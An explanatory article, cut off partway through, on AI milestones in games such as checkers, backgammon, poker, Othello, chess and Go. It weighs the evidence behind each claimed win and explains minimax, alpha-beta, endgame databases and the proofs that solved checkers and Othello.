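# Game milestones in AI, from checkers to heads-up limit hold 'em, and how long they took

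## Games as tests of AI, and what counts as a milestone

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s. A game milestone is a stated level of play, or a proof about a game, that a program reached on a known date. The best-known milestones are in board games. The checkers program Chinook took a world title in 1994, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the top human Go players in 2016. Poker is harder to compute because the players hide their cards from each other. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that they had "essentially weakly solved" heads-up limit Texas hold 'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program plays so close to perfectly that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to distinguish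 it from a perfect player. In 2026 researchers published a superhuman program for Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the ranks of its pieces.

Beating a champion over six games is much easier than outplaying every human reliably, and neither amounts to computing perfect play. In checkers, 13 years passed between a program winning the world title and the proof that perfect play leads to a draw. Any statement about how long a milestone took depends on which feat the date refers to and how good the evidence for that feat was.

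### Why researchers took up games

Before anyone had a working chess program, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which gave four reasons to start with chess. The rules define both the allowed moves and the goal. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Chess has discrete positions and moves, which suit a digital computer. Most people think that playing chess well requires thinking, so a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by the word. Shannon conceded that such a program might have no practical importance, but hoped that it would lead to machines for routing telephone calls, designing circuits, manipulating mathematical symbols and making decisions in simplified military operations.

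Alan Turing worked on a chess program at about the same time. He had no computer that could run it, so he did its calculations by hand, and it lost to a weak player. At IBM, Arthur Samuel chose checkers as a way to study learning. He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. The program started with only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter.

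Games had two further attractions. Victor Allis, a Dutch computer scientist who solved several of them, described games as small closed worlds. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) pointed out that a few rules determine every possible state in chess or Go, and that a program needs neither common sense nor natural language, both of which AI had failed at elsewhere. Games also come with human opponents and a score. Hans Berliner, who wrote chess and backgammon programs at Carnegie-Mellon University, thought this mattered more than anything else for progress in chess. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) argued that organized competition forces developers to face how good their programs really are, and that without it the world has to rely on the testimony of experts.

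### Game trees, minimax and hidden information

A very small game can introduce the theory. Ann lays a coin on the table, heads or tails up, and Ben guesses which side is up. If Ben is wrong, he pays Ann one dollar. If he is right, Ann pays him one dollar for heads and three dollars for tails. The game is *zero-sum* because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

The *game tree* is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Here it has two branches for Ann's choice, and each splits in two for Ben's call, which gives four endings. An ending is worth +1 to Ann if Ben calls wrongly. If he calls correctly, it is worth −1 if she chose heads and −3 if she chose tails.

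Suppose first that Ann leaves the coin in plain view. Both players then know everything that has happened, so this is a game of *perfect information*. Ben will always call correctly, which makes Ann's heads branch worth −1 to her and her tails branch −3, so she should choose heads. *Minimax search* reasons backward from the endings in this way, taking the minimum at the opponent's moves and the maximum at one's own. The value at the top of the tree, here −1, is the *game-theoretic value*, the result when both sides play perfectly.

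If Ann covers the coin with her hand, the payoffs stay the same, but Ben can no longer tell which of the two branches he is on. This makes it a game of *imperfect information*. Ben must make the same call on both branches, so nobody can evaluate each branch separately and work upward. Ann's best plan also changes. If she always plays heads, Ben will learn to call heads and she will lose a dollar every time. If she plays heads at random two times in three, a call of heads costs her on average (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1) = 1/3 of a dollar, and a call of tails costs her (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 1) = 1/3 as well. Ben can make sure she does no better by calling heads at random two times in three. The value of the covered game to Ann is therefore −1/3 of a dollar per play, averaged over many plays.

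A game can involve chance without hiding information. Backgammon players roll dice in the open, so both always know the full position, and the rolls only add branches to the game tree. Shannon noted that because chess has neither dice nor hidden pieces, every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. Two players of unlimited intellect would therefore know the result before the first move.

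No one can play chess by searching every possible game, because there are too many. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side in a typical game, which gives about 10^120 possible games. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. In practice, a machine can search a few moves ahead and use an *evaluation function* to estimate which side stands better. Shannon's example counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, then makes small corrections for mobility and weak pawns.

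Minimax works on such estimates just as it worked on true results when Ann used it with the open coin. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to evaluate. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. How well the procedure works depends on how far the program searches and how good the estimates are.

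### From beginner's play to a solved game

Shannon wanted a computer to play chess skillfully, perhaps as well as a good human. He set aside merely legal play as trivial and perfect play as impractical. Most game milestones fall between those two extremes.

| Milestone | What the program does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner level | Plays legally and holds its own against people new to the game | A few casual games |
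| Beating one strong player | Wins a game or short match against someone of proven strength | The score, and the opponent's own tournament record |
| Beating the champion | Wins a match of agreed length against the reigning champion | The score and the terms of the match |
| Superhuman | Is reliably stronger than the best human players | Many games, or a rating clearly above the best human's |
| Solved | Secures the game-theoretic value against any opponent | A proof or an exhaustive computation |

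Forecasters have used similar scales. Allis and colleagues made predictions in 1990 using one that Hsu (2018) reproduces in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*. It runs from amateur through grand master (beats most humans), world champion (equals the best human) and "over champion" (definitely better than the best human) to solved. A single match can seldom show whether a program has equalled the best human or surpassed them.

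A program that wins a match has "beaten the champion" whether the match was short or long, but only a long match gives much evidence of who is stronger. In the rating system that chess players use, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points, so a lead of 200 corresponds to about 76 percent. A program rated 100 points below the champion should score 36 percent. In a game without draws, it would still win a six-game match outright about one time in eight, but it would come out ahead over a hundred games less than one time in five hundred.

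### Three grades of "solved"

People use the word "solved" loosely, so Allis separated three meanings, which Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, still used in a survey of the field almost thirty years later:

- *Ultra-weakly solved*: the game-theoretic value of the starting position is known.
- *Weakly solved*: a strategy is known that secures at least that value from the start, for both players, with reasonable resources.
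- *Strongly solved*: such a strategy is known for every legal position, again with reasonable resources.

Without the clause about resources, one could call chess weakly solved today, since searching the whole game tree is a valid strategy in theory. Allis had in mind a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move, and admitted that the limit was open to discussion. The grades are nested. A strong solution is also a weak one, and a weak solution gives the game's value if the system plays both sides once. Allis counted a game as solved only if it had at least a weak solution, because an ultra-weak solution does not guarantee that the program can play at all.

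Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved, and its value is a draw. It shows the difference between weak and strong solutions. A weak solution only has to guarantee at least a draw from the empty board, so if the opponent blunders, the program may ignore a winning move and settle for a draw. A strong solution must play a winning move, because it has to get the best possible result from every legal position, including the one after the blunder.

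Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. John Nash proved in 1949 that the first player has a winning strategy, and Hsu sets out the proof. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so there are no draws, and one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, pretend it is not there, and follow the second player's strategy with the two sides of the board swapped. If that strategy ever calls for the cell where the extra stone already lies, the first player places another stone at random. An extra stone never does harm in Hex, so the first player wins too. The players cannot both win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player.

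The argument covers every board size but does not identify any good moves. Winning strategies took far longer to find and are known only for small boards. Hsu dates the 7×7 solution to 2001 and the 8×8 solution to 2009. Shannon had used similar reasoning on a chess variant in which a player may pass. White either has a winning first move or can pass, leaving Black with the mirror image of the same position, so White can at least draw. This is less than an ultra-weak solution because it leaves open whether White can win.

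### Beating every human without playing perfectly

In the 19th century, audiences watched a chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that it was a fraud, partly because it sometimes lost. Shannon called this a non sequitur, because Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally.

A superhuman program plays better than the best humans but can still be far from perfect, though people also confuse the two. If the best humans make a mistake on every tenth move and a program makes one on every thirtieth, the program will win match after match despite its mistakes. Neither its rating nor its record against people shows how much it could still improve, because nobody in the comparison plays perfectly. Only solving the game makes it possible to measure that. In 2002, a computation solved awari, an African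 game played with stones and pits, by establishing the exact value of every position that can arise. The best awari programs were already far stronger than any human, but the solution showed that their play was very far from perfect.

Allis observed that in a game the first player can win by force, a program with a weak solution needs no skill when it moves second. It is sure to lose against perfect play, so any move meets the definition of a weak solution. Such a program would never lose a match in which the players alternate sides, but a decent amateur might play second better than the program does.

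### Milestones on thin evidence

In 1962, Samuel wanted a good game to print in an anthology of AI research, so he had his checkers program play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* gives the year as 1962 and calls Nealey a self-described "checkers master", but some other accounts give 1963. The confusion may come from a rematch the year after the first game, when Nealey played six games against the program by mail, winning one and drawing five.

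The game barely counts as a win over one strong player when measured against the table. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the Chinook project, reviewed the record in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. IBM had billed Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players, but he first won the state title in 1966, four years after the game, and had not played in the major tournaments. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was level until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which let the program get a king. The program then made a blunder that should have let Nealey draw, but he missed it. Samuel's published notes had praised the program's blunder as a masterstroke.

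Samuel's program faced a better test in 1966, when it played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contestants for the world championship, and lost all eight. By then the story of its one win had spread, and many people concluded from it that checkers was solved, although the program did not qualify for any of the three grades. Even Allis, while warning against this exaggeration, described the man who lost that game as a master. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down a proposal for research on checkers. The official first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved that game thirty years ago.

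Berliner's backgammon program, BKG 9.8, has a much stronger claim. On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, it played Luigi Villa, the newly crowned world champion, for a winner-take-all purse of $5,000, and won the 7-point match 7–1. Berliner called it the first defeat of a world champion in a recognized intellectual activity by a man-made entity, which is a fair description of the event. The match was closer than the score suggests. The program won four of the five games, and the rest of its points came from doubling, the rule that lets a player raise the stakes in mid-game.

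Berliner then analyzed the games for evidence against the result and concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". The program had the better dice, and it made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to plainly bad. It also accepted a double that it should have refused, while Villa made no serious errors. When Berliner gave the program the 80 positions in which Villa had a free choice, it chose the same play in 51. In the other 29, its play was clearly better once and clearly worse seven times, and Berliner did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the rest.

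Beating Villa was weak evidence that the program played at champion level. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had about a one in three chance of winning a 7-point match against a world-class opponent. A player equal to Villa would have a one in two chance. A win is therefore only one and a half times as likely from a champion-class program as from an intermediate one, and even the margin of victory doesn't add enough evidence to tell them apart. The other evidence pointed to the lower level. An immediate predecessor, BKG 9.7, had lost in the third round of a tournament for intermediate players that May and had solved 66 percent of the problems in an intermediate textbook. Berliner, who was not a backgammon champion, still believed he was slightly better than the program. Villa's title was also less significant than it sounds, because he was world champion by winning the Monte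 Carlo tournament, according to the backgammon essay *The Computers*.

BKG 9.8 beat the backgammon champion in a match in 1979, but that date is misleading for champion-level play, which came in the 1990s with TD-Gammon. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon by self-play, using games it played against itself. In 1998 it lost a 100-game series to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by eight points. That narrow defeat is much better evidence of strength than BKG 9.8's victory.

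Mike Caro, a professional poker player, wrote ORAC (Caro spelled backward) for an Apple II home computer. It played two-player no-limit hold 'em, in which a player may bet any number of their chips, until one player had every chip. At the 1984 World Series of Poker, it faced some of the best players alive. In *World Series of Poker Memories*, McEvoy recalls beating it as the defending world champion and its first official opponent. By Caro's account in Poker1's *Decades later, poker history repeats itself*, ORAC held two-thirds of the chips in a match against Doyle Brunson, a two-time champion, when Brunson conceded after about an hour for lack of time. It lost another match to Brunson. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine* records that the casino owner Bob Stupak then beat ORAC in a heated televised match for $500,000.

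Caro has always maintained that ORAC was unlucky, and he has a point. In the first game against Stupak, ORAC bet all its chips with three of a kind, and Stupak called with two pair. ORAC was a strong favorite to win, but somebody kicked a cable, the computer needed a restart, and under the contract the hand did not count. Still, a single hand can decide a whole no-limit match, so ORAC's lead over Brunson in an unfinished match is no better evidence of its skill than the voided hand against Stupak. A few short matches are not enough to distinguish a world-class program from a mediocre one that got lucky.

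Readers could discount BKG 9.8's score because of the published analysis. Caro never documented ORAC in that way, and nobody has reproduced its results. Later programs did not make those results look more plausible, since the best poker programs in 2001 still played at the level of a strong intermediate human, on far faster machines.

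## Checkers and Othello: beating the champion, then solving the game

Othello, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play. The proof came 26 years after a program played the world champion, compared with 13 years for checkers.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson et al., 2007) reports that Tinsley lost three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1990 Chinook finished second to him at the U.S. Open without losing a game, which earned it the right to play for the title. According to *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996), the governing bodies refused to let a machine compete for a human championship. Tinsley resigned his title in protest, and the governing bodies then created a separate man-machine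 title so that the match could go ahead. Tinsley won the match in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley resigned the match and the title because he felt ill, so Chinook became world champion without winning a game. Within a week doctors diagnosed him with cancer, and he died the following April.

Six draws are almost no evidence of who was stronger. In 1992, 33 of the 39 games were draws, so if neither player had improved since, six in a row would happen about 37 percent of the time. The two had also drawn four games at the U.S. Championship shortly before the match, but ten draws in a row would have had nearly a one in five chance. The games themselves are mixed evidence. Tinsley escaped from the second game in Boston by finding the only move that saved him, while in one of the four tournament games he put the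 program under heavy pressure and exposed a serious bug. The 1992 score is also inconclusive, since a player facing an equal opponent would win at least four of six decisive games about a third of the time, and Tinsley's record over four decades is a better argument that he was stronger.

Chinook's later results are firmer evidence, though none of them came against Tinsley. The organizers in Boston flew in Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player. According to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*, that 20-game match ended with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook won a rematch in January 1995 by one game, with 31 draws. The two had also drawn all 18 games of a match in July 1994. Over the three matches, Chinook won two of 70 games and lost one, a 51 percent score that does not look superhuman.

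Other opponents did worse against Chinook. By early 1996, Ron King, then the highest-rated human, had lost seven games to it and drawn nine. Schaeffer and Lake counted one loss in the program's last 242 games against the world's strongest players, and the team traced Chinook's defeat by Lafferty to a programming error. In checkers a careful expert can usually hold a draw, so a program can be nearly unbeatable and still win few games against the best players. When Chinook retired from human competition in 1997, its rating was 200 points above the best human's. The evidence for superhuman play therefore dates from about 1995 or 1996, a little after Chinook won the title.

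Schaeffer and Lake called this "practically" solving checkers, as opposed to "provably" solving it. They thought a proof might be possible in the near future, but it took another eleven years.

### Why a proof can skip most positions

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Many cannot arise in a real game, but Schaeffer and Lake still counted nearly 10^18 after excluding the implausible ones. A computer examining a million positions a second would need more than 30,000 years to go through those that remain.

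A proof of the game's value can leave out most of the possible endings. A game that lasts four moves, two by each side, with three choices at every turn, has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible endings. To prove that the first player can get at least a draw, one needs to find only one good move for each of the first player's turns and check it against all three of the opponent's replies. This leaves 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 endings. If none is a loss for the first player, the other 72 do not matter, because the first player can always avoid them.

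Proving that the game is exactly a draw also requires showing that the opponent can always prevent a win. This part of the proof needs one good reply at each of the opponent's turns and must cover all three moves at each of the first player's turns, which again gives 9 endings. The two sets share one ending, reached when both sides play their chosen moves, so the whole proof needs 17 of the 81 endings. If the game lasted eight moves, it would need 161 of 6,561.

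The work of a proof generally grows roughly with the square root of the size of the full search. Schaeffer and Lake estimated on this basis that a proof for checkers might need as few as 10^9 positions. But nobody knows in advance which moves are good. If the chosen move loses, the program has to try another, and the search below the first one was wasted. A strong player like Chinook reduces the work because its first guess is usually right.

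### Working backward from the end

The Alberta group worked on checkers from both the start and the end of the game. They used *retrograde analysis* for the end, which computes the value of every position with few pieces. The program began with the 120 positions that have one piece, where the side that owns the piece has won. It then moved on to the 6,972 positions with two pieces, then to those with three, and so on.

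Müller, who worked on the checkers proof, describes the procedure as a series of sweeps. The program first records every position in which the game is already over, then looks for positions one move away from a recorded result. A position is a win for the player to move if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. If Black has two legal moves and only one is known to lose, the program leaves the position blank, and records a loss if a later sweep finds that the other move also loses. When a sweep adds nothing new, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which the program has already finished.

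The resulting *endgame databases* eventually covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, which the group compressed into 237 gigabytes. Some results are far beyond human analysis. In one ten-piece position, forcing a win takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves.

The group could not practically extend the databases to all 24 pieces of the starting position. There are 260 trillion positions with exactly 11 pieces, more than six times as many as in all the smaller databases together. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a database for the whole game would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. Searching forward from the start without databases was also impractical because, even under very optimistic assumptions, it would have meant searching about 10^21 positions, which would take more than a lifetime of computing.

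### Joining the two searches

The forward search only had to reach positions with ten pieces, where the databases supplied the exact result. This was easier because checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly.

One program, the manager, stored the top of the proof tree and chose which positions to examine next, favoring those that seemed to need the least work to affect the result of the starting position. It sent several hundred positions at a time to other computers. Each computer ran Chinook on a position for about 15 seconds and, if that produced no proof, spent 100 seconds running a second program designed to prove results. It returned a proven value, a bound such as "at least a draw", or only Chinook's estimate. At first the manager completed a provisional proof by treating any large estimated advantage as a win. It then raised the threshold for a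 win step by step and filled in the gaps until the proof no longer depended on estimates.

Black's opening move from square 9 to square 13 shows how little the proof had to establish. White has seven replies. The computers proved that one leads to a draw. For the other six, they only had to prove that Black gets at least a draw, which shows that White has nothing better. The opening move is therefore a draw. For Black's six other first moves, they only had to prove that none wins. By choosing which lines to prove, the group needed results for only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings.

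The computing took much longer than the forward search alone. The group worked on the databases for up to eight pieces from 1989 to 1996, then stopped because the rest of the problem was too hard for the computers of the day. When it started again in 2001, computing those databases took only a month. The group completed the ten-piece databases in 2005, and in the last year of the proof an average of 50 computers ran the forward search continuously. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* dates the end of the computation to April 27, 2007.

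Schaeffer and colleagues put the forward search at about 10^14 positions. This is far more than the 1996 estimate of 10^9, which assumed perfect guesses, but only one five-millionth of the full space. They checked their results for consistency, had some of the computations independently verified, and compared the main lines with published human analysis, finding mistakes only in the human analysis. They needed a new algorithm to deal with repetition. A position that counts as a draw because it has occurred before may not be a draw when the players reach it by another route, so a program that stores only the position can get the result wrong.

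Grandmasters had expected the draw for decades. The proof is only a weak solution, and it doesn't cover every opening used in tournaments. Organizers choose the first three moves at random to avoid dull games, and Kenneth Chang reported in 2007 that the group had solved 21 of the 156 openings in use.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that solving checkers would establish once and for all that computers are better than fallible humans. A program that follows the proof cannot lose from the standard starting position, which no human can guarantee. But it is not guaranteed to win, and Tinsley might have kept drawing with it for a long time, so the proof doesn't show how the 1994 match would have ended.

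### Othello: from Logistello to a solution

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc turns over any unbroken line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own color, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* notes in its timeline that Michael Buro's program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in 1997. Logistello won all six games. An equally strong player would win six in a row at most one time in 64, so this match is much better evidence of superiority than the six draws that made Chinook champion.

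Othello has about 10^28 positions, 20 million times as many as checkers. It is also badly suited to endgame databases. Checkers positions become simpler as pieces disappear, but each move in Othello adds a disc, and there are 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) ways to fill the board with two colors. Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, therefore relied on forward search in *Othello is Solved* (2023). Takizawa used Edax, a strong Othello program written by Richard Delorme, and divided the game's 60 moves into stretches of 10, 14 and 36.

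The board starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares in which the player to move has a legal move, counting mirror images and rotations once. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the value of each, and longer on those that looked close to a draw. Takizawa used these estimates to choose 2,587 positions and predict a result for each. If all the predictions were right, the starting position had to be a draw. The same shortcut as in the 81-ending game let Takizawa leave out more than 99.9 percent of the list.

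The next step was to prove the 2,587 predictions. For each position, another program looked 14 moves further and listed the positions with 36 empty squares whose values would show whether the prediction was correct. Edax then searched those to the end of the game. If a value contradicted the prediction, the listing program updated its records and produced a new list. This continued until no positions were left to check.

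Takuto Yamana (2024), in a Japanese article whose title means *Let's Settle "Othello Is Solved" in Black and White*, gave a likely reason for the split. Othello programs can search the last 36 moves exactly, if slowly, and evaluate positions near the start very accurately. Their quick estimates are less reliable in the middle of the game, so Takizawa had to keep correcting them.

All 2,587 predictions were right. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do so. At the speed Takizawa gives for Edax, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have taken about 1,300 years.

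Takizawa could not entirely rule out hardware errors, but most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and the programs and raw results are public. The strongest outside check of the method came from Delorme. In the 2023 TalkChess forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)*, one user worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might make it overlook good moves. Delorme replied that the altered setting does not discard any moves and that Edax turns off its risky shortcuts when it solves a position. He then read the new code and approved it. Three years later, no correction seems to have appeared, but nobody seems to have repeated the whole computation.

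Takizawa described the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. The program that plays it looks up its moves while more than 36 squares are empty, then leaves the rest to Edax, which can take a long time over some positions. It never loses, but it may miss a win after its opponent blunders. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) aims for a program that also takes full advantage of every mistake its opponent makes, provided that it has played from the start of the game. With perfect guesses about the best moves, finding such a solution takes a larger search than finding a weak one, by a factor only proportional to the length of the game. Takizawa has computed one for Othello on a 6×6 board.

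### What set the two waits

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the champion | 1994, title by forfeit after six draws | 1997, six wins to none |
| Weak solution | 2007 | 2023 |
| Wait | 13 years | 26 years |
| Possible positions | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^28 |
| Positions in the forward search | about 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Endgame databases | 39 trillion positions | none |

The checkers proof needed the same kind of endgame databases that Chinook used to play well, so the group had already done five years of work toward a solution when Tinsley withdrew. After 1996 the group paused to wait for better hardware, which accounts for about five of the 13 years between Tinsley's withdrawal and the proof. Computing the eight-piece databases took seven years the first time and a month the second, roughly an eighty-fold speedup.

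Othello needed far more computing than checkers. In 2007 Schaeffer and colleagues named it as the next popular game likely to be solved, but warned that it would take considerably more resources. The forward search for Othello was eventually about 15,000 times as large as the one for checkers, although examining a position does not take the same amount of computing in both games.

New methods seem to have mattered less. Takizawa credits the breakthrough to a more efficient search, and choosing the right 2,587 positions saved an enormous amount of work. But Yamana points out that researchers long ago devised this way of predicting results and then checking them. When Delorme tested the change to Edax on 37 positions, the total time fell only from 69.4 to 68.2 seconds, though these may not have been the lopsided positions Takizawa had in mind.

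The date of the Othello solution also depended on when someone with a supercomputer chose to use it on the game. Takizawa did most of the computing under a company rule that lets employees use 20 percent of their working time for their own projects. A larger group with the same machines might have finished sooner, so the 26 years after 1997 are an upper limit on how long solving the game had to take.

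The starting dates are uncertain too. If we count from 1996, when Chinook was clearly ahead of every human, the wait in checkers shrinks to 11 years. In Othello, the program that won 6–0 had probably been stronger than the champion for some time, which would make the gap between superhuman play and the solution longer than 26 years.

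## Chess and Go: two routes to beating the champion

Nobody has solved chess or Go, but programs have beaten the champions at both. In chess they did it mainly by searching more and more positions with a fairly simple evaluation function. That approach never worked for Go, where programs reached champion level only after learning to judge positions from examples.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A program that only has to choose a move can leave out much of the game tree, as the checkers proof did. *Alpha-beta pruning* is a form of minimax search that skips positions that cannot affect the choice, so it gives the same answer as the full search.

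Suppose White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. If the program evaluated every position, it would get these scores, from White's point of view:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

The program looks at all three replies to A and finds that White can count on +1. It then turns to B, where the first reply gives −7. B can therefore be worth no more than −7 to White, which is worse than A, so the program skips the other two replies. With C, the first reply gives +5, so the program has to go on, but the second gives −6 and it can skip the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree, the program keeps two limits. Alpha is the score White has already secured elsewhere, and beta is the score to which Black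 can already hold White. The program abandons any line whose score falls outside these limits.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five positions. If it had started with B and C and always left Black's best reply until last, it would have needed all nine. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines only about the square root of the full number of positions, the same saving as in a proof. A program can then look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Good chess programs come fairly close to perfect ordering because they first try the moves that looked best in a shallower search.

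### Faster machines, deeper search

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so searching one half-move (a move by one player) deeper multiplies the work of a plain minimax search by about 30. With well-ordered alpha-beta, it multiplies the work by only five or six. A computer six times as fast can therefore search about one half-move deeper in the same time, so every new generation of hardware made chess programs stronger, even without added chess knowledge.

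Many AI researchers were slow to accept that searching deeper could make up for missing chess knowledge, but tournament results in the 1970s and 1980s supported the idea. Chess 4.6, from Northwestern University, had its first major successes on a top-of-the-line Control Data computer. Belle, a chess-only machine built at Bell Laboratories, won the world computer championship in 1980 and became the first program to earn the title of U.S. master. Ken Thompson, one of its two designers, had versions of Belle play each other at different depths and found that an extra half-move of search added roughly 200 rating points, though the gain shrank as the search got deeper. Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, originally discarded unpromising moves early to save time, but no longer needed to when it ran on a Cray supercomputer.

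Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, ran its search on custom chips. In 1989 it won the world computer championship and beat David Levy 4–0. Levy, an international master, had been challenging programmers to defeat him for twenty years. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 the same year.

### Deep Blue and the 2006 date

IBM hired members of the Deep Thought team, and their next machine, Deep Blue, played Kasparov in February 1996. It won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2, with three wins and two draws. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

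In 1997, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, against perhaps two for Kasparov. In three minutes, a typical time for one move, it could examine about 36 billion. A plain minimax search of that size would reach about seven half-moves ahead, and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search about 14.

Schaeffer advised caution about the result. The match was an exhibition, and Deep Blue had not earned the right to play the champion, whereas Chinook had in checkers. Six games were also too few to establish who was better, since world championship matches have lasted between 16 and 48 games. The arithmetic supports him on the number of games. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of winning a six-game match outright. Over the two matches Kasparov was ahead, 6½–5½, although the machine had improved in between. IBM retired Deep Blue without a third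 match.

Other programs took several more years to clearly surpass the best humans. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with leading programs in 2003. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest rating any human had achieved was Kasparov's 2851.

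A lead of 51 points does not settle the date, because the Swedish list and the human list cover different groups of players, whose ratings may not be on quite the same scale. The date could easily be off by a year or two. But Deep Fritz also beat Kramnik, then the world champion, at the end of 2006, with two wins and four draws, and the rating gap has since grown far beyond any such error. By July 2020, according to AI Impacts, the best program was rated 3558, while the human record was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. A player with a lead of that size should score 98 percent against the other.

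### Why Go needed something else

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. Deep Blue searched 36 billion positions to look up to 14 half-moves ahead in chess. In Go, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search of that many positions would look less than nine half-moves ahead, in a game that often lasts more than 200. A good evaluation function might have made up for the lack of depth, but nobody could write one. In chess, counting pieces gives a fairly good estimate of who is ahead. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which can depend on a fight on the other side of the board dozens of moves later. Researchers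 spent decades writing rules to recognize safe groups and territory. *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)* (Müller, 2024) dates the decline of that work to about 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search arrived.

*Monte Carlo tree search* doesn't need an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays the game out with random or nearly random moves and checks who won, which is easy once the board is full. One such game provides almost no evidence, but after thousands of them, a move that won 60 percent of the time is probably better than one that won 40 percent.

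The program does not divide these games equally among the moves. In each round it starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves through the part of the tree it has already built. When it comes to a new position, it adds that position to the tree and plays one random game from there. It then updates the record of every position it passed on the way. One common rule for choosing the most promising move is to take the highest value of

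*w*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of games the program has tried with that move, *w* is how many of those it won, and *N* is the total for all moves. Suppose that after 100 games move A has won 36 of 60, B has won 15 of 30 and C has won 4 of 10. The formula gives 0.88 for A, 0.89 for B and 1.08 for C. The program tries C next despite its poor record, because ten games are too few to rule it out. If C keeps losing, its score soon drops below the others. The tree grows deep below good moves and stays shallow everywhere else.

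Go programs improved quickly with Monte Carlo tree search but did not reach the level of the top players. In 2013 Crazy Stone, a program by Rémi Coulom, who had named the method, beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but it began the game with four stones already on the board as a handicap.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it through self-play. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from positions in self-play games, each labeled with the winner.

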